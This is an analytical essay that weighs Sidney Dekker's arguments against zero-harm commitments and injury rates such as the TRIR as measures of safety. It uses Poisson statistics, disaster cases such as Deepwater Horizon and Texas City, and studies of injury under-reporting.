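# Sidney Dekker's critique of zero-harm goals and of injury rates as a measure of safety

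## What an injury rate measures, and what Dekker says it cannot show

Sidney Dekker is a safety scientist and former airline pilot who is now a professor at Griffith University in Australia. Since the early 2000s he has written about how organisations explain and count their accidents. He argues that a low injury count does not show that an organisation is safe, and that a commitment to zero harm can hide harm and draw attention away from the risk of disaster. His arguments concern workplaces such as building sites, oil rigs, refineries and airlines, where managers often treat injury statistics as the main evidence of safety.

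The statistic at issue is the injury rate: the number of recorded injuries divided by the hours that people worked. The usual American form is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. It covers injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that lead to loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, and it expresses them per 200,000 hours:

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

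The TRIR is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred people working full time put in about that many hours in a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers hurt in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company with 3 recordable injuries in 350,000 hours, which has a TRIR of 1.71. Dekker more often writes of TRIFR, a similar rate that companies usually give per million hours. On that scale the same company scores 8.57. People mix the two up. An article in the construction press, ENR's *New Construction Safety Alliance Questions Accepted Wisdom*, defines the rate per million hours and, one sentence later, gives the formula with 200,000. A narrower rate counts only lost-time injuries, which keep a worker away from work for at least a set period, usually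 one day or shift.

Companies report injury rates to their boards and use them to compare themselves with competitors, judge managers and decide which contractors may bid for work. Insurers and investors also look at them. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's (CSRA) *Annual Safety in Practice Report* (2025), which draws on the experience of 72 companies, has a section on injury rates as targets that carry a reward. The INGAA Foundation (2024), an American pipeline industry body, wants its members to move away from "over-reliance" on the TRIR when they evaluate contractors. Others equate the rate with safety. According to the trade site ForConstructionPros, the best participants in one American builders' programme had 85% fewer recordable incidents than the industry average and incident rates "658% safer". The two figures appear to express the same comparison, since if a rate is 85%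 below the average, the average is between six and seven times that rate.

Many companies commit to having no accidents or no harm. Dekker calls this a zero vision; companies also say zero harm, vision zero or zero accident vision. Dekker (2014) observed in *Employees* that it needs a large system of surveillance and measurement, because somebody has to count injuries to know whether there were any.

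In *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety* (2021), Dekker and Tooma described safety as the presence of capacities that make work go well even when conditions vary, rather than as the absence of bad events. Dekker calls this approach "safety differently", and it is close to what the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls Safety-II. The argument is that far more work goes well than goes wrong, so studying only injuries is a poor way to learn what makes work go well.

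Most of Dekker's objections to injury rates still apply if one rejects that definition and uses a more ordinary one, in which safety means a low chance that people will get hurt. Last year's injury count is then a sample from which to estimate that chance, and it may be a poor sample or a sample of the wrong thing.

### Doctors, gun owners and the counting of errors

Dekker's suspicion of counts goes back at least to an early paper about human error, *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2006). The US Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and Dekker divided this by the country's 700,000 physicians. On the upper estimate, each doctor accounts for 0.14 deaths a year, or one death for every seven doctors. The country also had 80 million gun owners and about 1,500 accidental gun deaths a year, or 0.000019 deaths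 per owner. By this calculation, doctors are 7,500 times as deadly as gun owners.

He called the comparison ridiculous and intended it to be. The arithmetic is right, so the problem must be in the inputs. The gun figure counts only accidental deaths, which excludes every murder and suicide. The medical figure depends on someone judging whether an error killed a patient who was already ill, and using the lower of the Institute's own estimates more than halves the ratio, to about 3,350. Deaths per person is also a strange measure to use here, because doctors treat sick people all day while most guns sit unused. The calculation also leaves out the patients whom doctors save.

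Dekker also cited an experiment that Hollnagel and René Amalberti reported in 2001. Pairs of observers, one a psychologist and the other an air traffic controller, watched controllers at work and counted their errors. The observers had trained in the same method and used the same classification scheme, but they recorded substantially different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The controllers they had watched then explained that some of the "errors" were deliberate strategies for problems the observers had not noticed.

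Dekker concluded from this that an error does not exist apart from the scheme and the community of specialists that make it visible. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, and further than a critic of injury rates needs to go. A crushed hand is not open to interpretation in the way a "procedure error" is. People can negotiate whether the injury is logged and under which heading, but they have less room to do so as injuries get worse, and almost nobody can reclassify a death. The lesson of the 2006 paper therefore applies best to minor injuries, which unfortunately make up most of an injury rate.

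### The case against the measure

Dekker and Tooma (Michael Tooma is at the law firm Clyde & Co) begin with the definition of an injury. Supervisors, often with safety staff, decide for themselves whether to record one. How much this matters depends on how many cases are borderline. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) covers 31 North American utilities and construction firms over 22 months. The firms logged 2,793 recordable injuries, including 4 deaths, and another 4,992 injuries that needed only first aid and so were not counted in the TRIR. If supervisors had classed one in ten of those first-aid cases as recordable, the firms' combined rate would have been 18% higher, with no one hurt any worse. The rate also gives little weight to severity. Each of the 4 deaths counts as much as a cut that needs stitches, and a near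 miss that could have killed someone does not count at all.

The choice of denominator also affects the rate. Dekker and Tooma write that a rate per hour describes shifts, not people or jobs. If the company with 3 injuries in 350,000 hours also counted 150,000 hours of injury-free office work, its TRIR would fall from 1.71 to 1.2, but the building site would be just as dangerous as before. This weakens comparisons between different kinds of business most. It doesn't affect comparisons between contractors who do the same work and count the same hours.

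A third complaint, from Dekker and Tooma, is that lost-time injuries and the rates derived from them began as measures of productivity. They say these measures show lost production time, but not how much the worker suffered or what conditions led to the injury. A measure's origin does not settle what it is useful for now, but the complaint has some force for lost-time injuries, because a worker with a broken wrist who comes in to sit at a desk has lost no shift. It has less force for the TRIR. Hallowell and colleagues note that its definition comes from the record-keeping rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a safety statute.

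Dekker and Tooma also warn directors that a low injury rate will not protect them in court. Their example is the US government's suit against BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which went ahead although the rig had gone a long time without a reported injury. The example is weaker than it looks because the government sued under the Clean Water Act, and a good injury record is no defence to a claim about spilled oil. Their argument from directors' legal duties is better. Directors in Australia and New Zealand have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to keep up their knowledge of safety matters, understand the operation and its risks, provide resources, respond to information about hazards and check that all this happens. A TRIFR alone does not show that a director has done any of these things.

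### How much of a rate is luck

Dekker and Tooma write that injuries are so rare relative to hours worked that claims of a significant change or difference never have a statistical basis. This is their most damaging objection for anyone who has to compare two records, but also the one they state most loosely. Hallowell and colleagues, a group of academics and safety managers led by a professor of construction engineering at the University of Colorado, calculated when it is true.

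They treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny and constant chance of injury, independent of every other hour. The number of injuries in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events. If a firm should expect λ injuries in a period, the chance that it has exactly N is:

P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

Suppose a firm of a hundred people has a true rate of one injury a year. With λ = 1, the chance of no injuries in a given year is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, of two 18%, and of three 6%. The firm's TRIR can therefore be 0, 1, 2 or 3 by chance alone, even if nothing about the firm changes. A client with ten such firms among its bidders should expect three or four of them to report no injuries for the year.

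The same reasoning works backwards, from an injury count to the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. Hallowell and colleagues calculate this range with the Wilson interval. For events as rare as injuries, the formula simplifies so that, after x injuries, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from x + 1.92 − 1.96√(x + 0.96) to x + 1.92 + 1.96√(x + 0.96). Multiplying both ends by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked turns them into rates. The paper applies the interval to some invented companies.

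| | Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| Company C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

B's injury rate is nearly twice C's, but chance could explain the difference. Together the companies had 31 injuries in 6.98 million hours, and B worked 14% of those hours. If both had the same underlying rate, we would expect B to have between 4 and 5 of the injuries. It would have 7 or more about 13% of the time by chance alone (a one-sided p-value of about 0.13), and statisticians usually require 5% or less before they call a difference real. Hallowell and colleagues reach the same conclusion less carefully. They write that C's distribution fits entirely within B's, but by their own figures C's interval starts at 0.54 and B's at 0.69.

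The best single guess is still that people at B get hurt more often, and a client who knew nothing else would be right to lean slightly towards C. But rates of 1.4 and 0.8 don't establish a real difference between the two companies, let alone justify disqualifying B.

The intervals matter most for clean records, and the rule of three is a quick way to estimate their upper limit. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to about 5% when np is 3, so a record of no events in n trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3/n. A firm with no injuries in a million hours, a year's work for 500 people, could therefore have a true TRIR as high as 0.6. Hallowell and colleagues give 0.77 because they use a two-sided, slightly more conservative interval.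 For a firm of 50 people, the limit after a clean year is 6, while the average in American construction is below 4, judging by a comparison in their paper. A firm that size with an injury rate 50% above the average would still have about a 5% chance of reporting zero injuries in a year.

Dekker and Tooma make a related argument from control theory. A manager who uses the injury count to guide decisions gets no further guidance from it once it reaches zero, and "goes blind". This applies only to a manager who watches nothing else, because reports of near misses and broken equipment would still provide plenty of information.

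The calculation assumes that injuries are independent, but real ones probably cluster, as when one collapsing scaffold hurts three people. Clustering makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, so accurate intervals would be, if anything, wider.

But the formula also shows where Dekker and Tooma overreach, because the intervals narrow as hours accumulate. At 5 million hours, about 2,500 full-time workers for a year, the paper's table gives an interval of 1.52 to 2.64 for a TRIR of 2.0 and 0.68 to 1.48 for a TRIR of 1.0. These intervals do not overlap, so a company of that size that halved its rate from 2 to 1 would have good statistical grounds to say that something had changed, even if only how it recorded injuries. "Never" is therefore wrong for large employers and large differences, though it is about right for small firms, single projects and monthly reports. It is also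 about right for the decimals, since a company would need some 300 million hours to report a TRIR of 1.0 as lying between 0.95 and 1.05.

### The study of ten firms

The points in the last few paragraphs follow from a formula alone, but Hallowell and colleagues also analysed data. Ten construction companies, all members of the industry-funded Construction Safety Research Alliance, gave them monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers fitted statistical models to each company's history, tested the models' predictions against data they had held back, and ran simulations to estimate how much of the variation was chance. They concluded that the TRIR is 96 to 98% random, that a company needs at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicts its future rate reasonably well, and that changes in the TRIR have no discernible association with deaths.

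The study's headline figure of 3.26 trillion hours of work cannot be right. Over 15 years, it comes to 217 billion hours a year, or about 109 million full-time workers in ten companies, at 2,000 hours per person. The Construction Industry Institute, which collects safety statistics from its members, received 1.9 billion hours from 61 organisations for 2024 and 1.02 billion from 51 for 2021. At the 2024 average, ten such organisations would need more than ten thousand years to work 3.26 trillion hours. The most likely explanation is that the figure is a thousand times too large, though this is a guess. A total of 3.26 billion hours would mean about 11,000 workers per company, which is believable for large contractors and utilities. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, the peer-reviewed version by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), also gives the total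 in trillions. ENR printed 3.6 trillion, and no correction or published reply seems to have appeared. The 2020 report also gives the period as 17 years on its opening page but 15 in the text.

The error does not affect the intervals, the 37%, the rule of three or the comparison of B with C, because those come from the formula. But the three empirical findings depend on a dataset whose size the researchers appear to have misstated, and on methods they describe in full only in a doctoral thesis by one of them, Rico Salas.

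The figure of 96 to 98% means that Hallowell and colleagues' best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4% of trials. That is not a share of the variation, so it does not show that injury rates contain almost no information, though people quote it as if it did. They also modelled each company separately, so the figure describes how unpredictably one company's rate moves over time, not whether companies differ from one another in a lasting way. Bayona and colleagues, Hallowell among them, later found signs that they do. Trained assessors visited sites and recorded what share of the most dangerous hazards, such as suspended loads and falls from height, had a safeguard that would work even if somebody made a mistake. That share was nearly 4 percentage points lower for each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours over the previous 18 months, after adjusting for the type of firm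 (p = 0.02). The firms were volunteers and the final sample was small, but a rate that was pure noise should not be related to what assessors see on site.

If the hours were really billions, the finding about deaths is weakened most. The firms that Bayona and colleagues studied had 4 deaths in 361 million hours. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours would include about 36 deaths, spread over ten companies and 15 years. With so few deaths, researchers could detect only a very strong link between injury rates and deaths. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that a year without injuries is weak evidence of safety.

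## Judging whether a low injury rate means a low risk of disaster

A large company can work enough hours to make its injury rate statistically reliable. A low rate then shows that its workers seldom get hurt in the ways workers usually get hurt. Anyone who also treats it as evidence about the risk of explosions has to assume that small and large accidents have the same causes.

The assumption goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, a manager at the Travelers Insurance company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From reports that supervisors had written in the 1920s, he calculated that of every 330 incidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers draw this as a pyramid, and many take it to mean that reducing the number of incidents at the base will also reduce the number of major injuries at the top. The belief is still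 common. Jim Loud (2016), a safety consultant who rejects it, cites a poll in which 86% of safety professionals called Heinrich's theories completely or somewhat valid.

The ratio could be right and still be useless for preventing deaths. Suppose 20 of a plant's 29 minor injuries are cut hands and the other 9 are falls. Better gloves would prevent the 20 cuts, but the chance of a major injury would not change. Fewer minor injuries mean fewer deaths only where one cause produces both, as with falls from ladders, which may bruise a worker or kill him. The pyramid is therefore most plausible for personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and other injuries to individual workers, and least plausible for process safety, which means keeping oil, gas and chemicals inside the plant. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) call the idea of common causes a myth, and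 their main example is an oil rig.

### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well off the coast of Louisiana and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. The rig belonged to Transocean, which was drilling the well for BP. Executives of both companies were on board that day to congratulate the crew on its safety record.

Accounts of that record differ. Dekker and Pitzer describe six years of "supposed incident-free and injury-free performance". Loud, following the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, gives seven years without a lost-time injury. The second claim is narrower and easier to believe, since people can get hurt without missing a shift.

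If the crew reported injuries honestly, their clean record was probably due to skill rather than luck. If a hundred people were aboard at any time and each worked twelve hours a day, they would have worked about 3 million hours in seven years. By the rule of three, having no lost-time injuries in that many hours makes a true rate above 0.2 per 200,000 hours unlikely. But hours are the wrong unit for blowouts, because a rig runs that risk once or a few times per well. If the crew had drilled 30 wells in those years without a blowout, by the same rule the true risk could still be as high as one in ten per well.

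The signs of trouble on the last day had nothing to do with injuries. One came from a reduced-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to check whether the seal holds. Another came from the flow of fluid. If more comes out of a well than the crew pumps in, oil or gas is entering it. Hopkins judged that the visiting executives could have looked into either sign and might have averted the disaster. Dekker and Pitzer quote him as an example of hindsight bias, because the visitors did not know how the day would end. The same bias affects their own argument, since the visit looks like a sign of complacency mainly because of what happened a few hours later.

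Transocean's own figures show how little an explosion can move a company's injury rate. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, sets the rates beside the deaths:

| | TRIR | Potential severity rate | Employee deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

Transocean's workforce put in 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a TRIR of 0.74 means about 150 recordable cases. The nine employees who died on the Deepwater Horizon added about 0.04 to the rate, and the other two victims were not counted because they did not work for Transocean. The fall from 0.77 to 0.74 could easily have been due to chance, since the 95% interval for 150 cases runs from 0.63 to 0.87 and includes the rates of all three years. Transocean nevertheless told shareholders that it had recorded "the best year in safety performance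 in our Company's history". Transocean (2011) quotes the passage in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, which had asked the company to justify it.

The potential severity rate was meant to be a better measure. Managers scored each incident by how badly it could have ended, from 1 point for first aid to 30 for a death, so a near miss could count heavily. This rate also improved in 2010. The published scale has no score above 30, even for an event that could kill everyone aboard, so one blowout has little effect on a rate that also counts a year's dropped tools.

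A quarter of the executives' target bonus depended on these two rates. Under the formula, they would have earned 115% of the target for safety in the year of the explosion. The chief executive proposed paying nothing for the half tied to the TRIR, and the directors on the pay committee agreed because of the deaths, but they paid the other half. The safety part made up about 17 percentage points of a total bonus of 44.8% of target. The same committee had paid nothing for safety in 2008, after two deaths, and no executive bonus at all in 2009, after four.

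These decisions fit Dekker's argument only in part. The formula rewarded executives for a number that a disaster barely changed. But the directors overrode it three years in a row, so they can't have believed that a low rate was the same as safety. They still kept safety performance in the bonus plan for 2011.

### Texas City, West and Lac-Mégantic

Dekker and Pitzer list three more disasters at companies that they say had reported high levels of safety performance. The evidence is good for one of them, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. According to Loud, the refinery's recordable injury rate had just reached its lowest level ever, a third of the industry's average, and staff had received awards and extra pay for it. Many of the dead had come straight from a lunch in honour of their safety record. Investigators later found unworkable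 procedures and overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment. Dekker and Pitzer add that BP had cut several thousand American jobs before the explosion, and that many experienced engineers had left.

Dekker and Pitzer give no figures for the other two cases. In 2013, a fire and explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas killed 15 people, and a Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47. Dekker and Pitzer cite two works for the claim that all the companies on their list had good records. One is the official report on the Deepwater Horizon, published in 2011, two years before either event.

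Even a good injury rate at these two companies would have been weak evidence of a low risk of disaster. A railway's injury rate counts only its workers, and the people who died in Lac-Mégantic were in the town, so the deadliest event on the list would have left the rate unchanged. A fertiliser dealer is a small business, and one with a dozen employees and a TRIR of 3, close to the American construction average, still has about a 70% chance of a year without a recordable injury. Without injury figures, neither company belongs on a list of firms with good records.

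Loud's third example is better. In 2013 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, gave the chemical company DuPont its top safety award. In November 2014 a chemical release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas.

### Invulnerability and the decoy

Dekker offers two explanations of how a low injury rate could make a disaster more likely. The first, which he sets out with Pitzer, is that years of low rates make managers feel invulnerable. They credit their success to skill rather than luck, grow more confident that their procedures will alert them to anything important, and stop believing warnings that don't fit this belief. Dekker and Pitzer take this explanation from older research on disasters, including Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

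The official inquiry supports a version of this. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling distinguished occupational safety from process safety and blamed the loss of the rig on a series of missteps and a general failure of management. It wrote that the industry's business culture "succumbed to a false sense of security", in a passage quoted in a briefing by Network Rail, the owner of Britain's railway tracks. But the Commission attributed this to the absence of major crises and the money to be made in deep water. A lack of major accidents can make people complacent whatever the injury rate. BP also had its own doubts. Dekker and Pitzer report that two years before the blowout, the company warned that its risk processes had become too numerous and too cumbersome to manage.

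The second explanation is misdirected attention. Dekker and Tooma write that a single metric can work as a decoy, drawing an organisation's attention away from risks that are building up elsewhere. Managers who spend their hours on handrails and gloves have less time for valves and cement, and bonuses for low injury numbers make this worse. This can happen even to managers who don't feel invulnerable, because they could worry about safety all day but focus on the wrong hazards. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated both Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon, came to a similar view. Loud quotes its investigators as finding that the whole oil industry was "focusing too narrowly on personal safety issues" and that this had led to complacency about major hazards.

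The decoy argument is the more convincing of the two, because time and money spent on one hazard are unavailable for another. But these cases don't show where the attention would have gone otherwise. A company that stopped counting injuries might inspect its wells more closely, or it might do less inspection overall.

Dekker and Pitzer also appeal to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another will produce accidents because of how they are built. This argument does not fit well with either explanation. If the risk comes from the system's structure, a low injury rate is irrelevant to it, and managers who ignored the rate would face much the same danger.

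### The Finnish builders

Dekker also relies on two statistical studies, which would be stronger evidence than any list of cases if they showed what he thinks they show. For the first, which covers Finland from 1977 to 1991, Dekker and Pitzer report a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and fatalities (p < 0.001). They interpret this to mean that "the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its fatality rate".

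*Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) compared fatality rates with non-fatal accident rates and economic activity in Finnish construction and manufacturing, using data for each whole industry, not individual sites. Each industry had fifteen data points, one per year. The reported p-value is about what one would calculate for construction's correlation of −0.82 if the years were independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so the p-value overstates the certainty. In manufacturing, the correlation was not statistically significant.

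Yearly totals cannot support a claim about individual sites. Every year, the sites with the most injuries could also have the most deaths, while across the industry recorded injuries fell over time and deaths per worker rose. The yearly figures would then show a strong negative correlation between injuries and deaths, even though the sites with more injuries were more dangerous. Inferring from that correlation that sites with fewer injuries are more dangerous would be an ecological fallacy. Arnold Barnett (2015), an MIT statistician whose work on airlines Dekker also cites, gives an example from aviation. Airlines from rich countries have much lower death rates overall than other airlines. But on routes between rich countries and the rest of the world, where both kinds fly, the risk of death per flight from 2000 to 2015 was 1 in 2 million on rich-country airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on the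 others.

Saloniemi and Oksanen's abstract suggests a simpler explanation of the Finnish figures. The fatality rate in construction rose as the volume of building work fell. A slump may also reduce the number of minor injuries on record, because workers who fear for their jobs have a reason not to report a sprain, but they cannot conceal a death. The slump would then account for both trends, and neither would have caused the other. Saloniemi and Oksanen warn that non-fatal accident statistics depend on how people produce them. They conclude that different types of accident have different causes, which weakens the case for the pyramid but does not show that a low injury count is dangerous.

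The pattern also disappears when all sectors in Finland are counted together. In Statistics Finland's yearly counts, the correlation between workplace accidents and deaths from 1977 to 1991 is −0.03. Without 1991, when recorded accidents fell by a sixth, it is +0.23. These are counts rather than rates, so they do not refute the result for construction, but they show how much one year can change a correlation based on only fifteen.

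Loud mentions American studies that found higher construction fatality rates in states with lower overall incident rates. These studies have the same weakness, since states may differ in how fully employers report injuries, and state rates, like yearly rates, don't show whether the pattern holds at individual building sites.

### The airlines

The second study does compare individual companies. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang measured the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

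Q = V ÷ N

N is the number of flights, and V is the sum of the shares of passengers killed on each flight, so a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. The big established American airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996 and had 15 fatal accidents, with a V of 6.63. Dividing V by N puts a passenger's risk of dying on a flight at about 1 in 6.7 million.

Barnett and Wang then correlated this risk with the rates of non-fatal events at major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly fewer deaths.

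Dekker and Pitzer write that passengers' mortality risk "goes up when they board airlines that report fewer incidents". The correlation for incidents is −0.10, so incident rates account for 1% of the variation in risk. Even a correlation of −0.34 would need at least 34 airlines to be statistically significant, and far fewer than 34 had the yearly revenue of more than a billion dollars needed to count as major. Barnett and Wang report no significance test for these correlations, and elsewhere in the same article they argue that the differences in death risk between the airlines may be due to chance. If those differences are mostly chance, any correlations with them are too. USAir had more than half of V in that decade, but if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance of some airline having so large a share. In the decade before, USAir's risk had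 been only about a fifth of the others'.

Differences in reporting do not explain the negative correlations between airlines very well, although a careful airline might log more incidents and crash less. An airline can leave out a minor incident far more easily than a serious accident, so differences in reporting should produce the strongest negative correlation for incidents and the weakest for serious accidents. The actual order is the reverse. Barnett (1997) had pointed this out in a talk, noting that removing the minor events made the indicator worse. With correlations this small, however, the order may be due to chance. Better reporting may well explain a trend over time that Barnett and Wang also describe, in which reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s while death risk fell by two thirds.

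Barnett and Wang found no positive correlation, so they advise against using non-fatal events to measure how safe an airline currently is. They still want safety staff to learn from every such event.

### Good records without disasters

Dekker's list of disasters includes only companies that had one, so adding more examples would not show whether a good injury rate is a warning sign. To show that, one would also need to know how many companies had good rates and no disaster. If injury rates had no connection with disasters, and 80% of refineries had good rates, about 80% of refinery explosions would still happen at refineries with good rates. Writers also pick cases for their irony, so they tend to leave out refineries that exploded after years of bad injury rates.

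Transocean's fleet gives a rough idea of how many other rigs had clean injury records. In correspondence that Transocean (2011) reproduced, the regulator's staff put the company's other rigs at about 130. If the hours worked in 2010 were spread evenly, each rig had roughly 310,000, which at the fleet's TRIR means an average of a little over one recordable injury per rig that year. By chance alone, about a third of the rigs, or some forty, would have had no recordable injury. All of the company's deaths that year happened on one rig. Seven years without a lost-time injury is harder to achieve than one clean year, but Dekker and Pitzer do not say how many other rigs managed it.

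The selection objection is not an adequate defense of the pyramid, because a few clear counterexamples, such as Texas City, are enough to refute the claim that a low injury rate guarantees a low risk of disaster. Injury rates also leave out most of what matters for process safety, such as pressure readings, overdue maintenance and harm to people outside the company. So it is reasonable to say that a low injury rate is weak evidence that the risk of an explosion is low.

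The claim that a low injury rate signals danger needs much more evidence than it has. The Finnish result concerns a national industry over fifteen years, the airline correlations are close to zero, and the disaster cases have no comparison group. Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths. Bayona and colleagues linked higher injury rates to weaker safeguards, which suggests the opposite, although those safeguards were against hazards such as falls, not blowouts.

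Dekker is more careful about causes than many who quote him. He and Tooma write that inappropriate metrics do not themselves cause disasters, which they attribute to working conditions, the state of repair of equipment, corporate strategy and lack of resources, among others. They claim a link between few injuries and more disasters only for organisations that are already safe, and introduce it with the words "while not proving a causal relationship". They thus accept that the correlation may not be causal, but still assume that it exists, which the studies Dekker cites have not established for individual companies.

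## Judging a zero commitment: does it prevent harm or hide it?

People who defend zero visions can accept much of the case against injury rates, because they deny that a zero vision is about the rate. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, assume that all accidents, harm and work-related diseases are preventable, and define the vision as a commitment to prevent them. They call it a journey or a process, and say that critics mistake it for a target. On this view, a company that commits to zero and then has twelve injuries in a year has not failed and can learn from each one.

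The case for zero is partly moral. In *The Zero Safety Paradox*, Kunz has doubts about zero goals but finds it hard to justify any other number. He imagines a company on a "Journey to One", which would have to pick somebody each year to get hurt. This is a good argument against planning for one injury, but a company could also set no numerical target.

A zero commitment need not cover all harm. Dekker, Long and Wybo (2015), in *Zero vision and a Western salvation narrative*, report that Zwetsloot and five co-authors allowed in 2013 that a zero vision could cover only severe accidents and treat minor accidents and near misses as inevitable and useful to learn from. Jean-Luc Wybo co-wrote both papers, so the two camps are not entirely separate. This promise is much more modest than the 2017 one, which covers all harm and disease. When Kunz asked safety professionals what zero meant to them,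 one said no serious injuries, deaths or environmental damage, and another said no blame. Anyone who is promised zero should therefore ask what the promise covers.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also list ways to misuse the vision, most of which match Dekker's own criticisms. They write that companies go wrong when they treat zero as a target and hold people accountable for reaching it, perhaps through financial incentives, or when they concentrate on incident rates. They also warn against relying on more rules and tighter control of behaviour, and against assuming that one approach will improve both personal and process safety.

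The two sides disagree about how often companies avoid these mistakes. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that companies committed to zero gave workers more say than other leading firms did, and came closer to a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. They concede that the research is limited. Much of it is Zwetsloot's own, and it describes companies that took safety seriously anyway, so it can't separate the effect of the commitment from that of good management.

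In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles* (2017), the British construction researchers Sherratt and Dainty asked why a belief that all accidents are preventable would not lead to a target of no accidents. They argued that zero is a number and people will read it as one. If the vision is really about innovation and learning, its supporters could call it "Innovative Safety" and avoid the confusion. They also re-examined one of the success stories, a New Zealand aluminium smelter. Its managers had aimed for the number zero and had got their results by persisting with the hierarchy of controls, the standard rule that removing a hazard comes before protective equipment.

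The point about the name is strong because most workers encounter a company's policy as a slogan and a scoreboard. Dekker adds that the slogan gives them nothing to act on. In a blog post partly reprinted in SafetyRisk's *Zero Harm or Zero Pessimism*, he writes that a goal defined by its outcome leaves an organisation not knowing what to change.

### Managing the number

Dekker's most practical objection is that zero visions encourage metric gaming, which means improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. This starts when a company ties bonuses, contracts and promotions to its injury count. Dekker and Pitzer point out that the count depends on many things managers do not control. But managers have a good deal of influence over what gets recorded, so manipulating the record becomes what Dekker and Pitzer call "a logical response".

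Suppose a hundred-person site has a true average of one recordable injury a year, and its manager will get a bonus for a year with no recorded injuries. The chance of such a year is 37%. Halving the danger with better equipment and training would raise the chance to 61%. Keeping half of the injuries off the record would raise it by the same amount, and would be cheaper and work immediately.

A target of zero creates a stronger temptation to hide injuries than a target of few injuries. If the reward depends on a clean record, the first report forfeits all of it and later reports make no difference. The pressure not to report therefore falls entirely on the first injured worker, who at a small site may be the only one.

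Dekker lists several ways to keep injury figures low. Companies test injured workers for drugs, which discourages reports, move injuries into a milder category, or put injured people on light duties so that no shift is lost. According to Dekker and colleagues, some workers carry their own first-aid kits so that they can treat themselves without telling anyone. Dekker and Pitzer's most extreme example is flying the bodies of dead workers to the contractor's home country, but they name no company that did this. Light duties are harder to judge, since they can help a worker recover as well as keep the figures low.

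Dekker and colleagues take one of their two main cases from a magazine article published in 2000. In a food warehouse with 150 workers, everybody received a prize, such as a $50 gift certificate, for each month in which nobody reported an injury. A single report cancelled everyone's prize, so at $50 each an injured worker could cost the others about $7,500. Management later made anyone who reported an injury wear a fluorescent orange vest for a week, so colleagues knew whom to blame for the lost prizes. Dekker and colleagues don't say how many injuries went unreported as a result, but few schemes seem better suited to discouraging reports.

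In the other case, a court sentenced a construction contractor's safety manager to six and a half years in prison for lying about injuries at a power utility's sites in Tennessee and Alabama between 2004 and 2006. More than 80 injuries were not recorded promptly, and the contractor collected $2.5 million in safety bonuses, then had to pay back twice that amount. The injuries included broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias, so concealment can extend to serious injuries. Hiding the injuries also caused harm. The head of the American workplace safety regulator said that injured workers had been denied medical treatment or had to wait for it, and that the underlying hazards went unaddressed.

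Neither case shows how common such behaviour is. Both involve payments for low injury counts, which a company can offer or avoid whether or not it has a zero vision. Zwetsloot and colleagues would class both cases as misuse. Somebody assessing a company can therefore learn more from its pay scheme than from its slogan. A company that promises zero but pays nobody for a low count has removed an important reason to hide injuries, although a manager may still fear losing a contract or a promotion.

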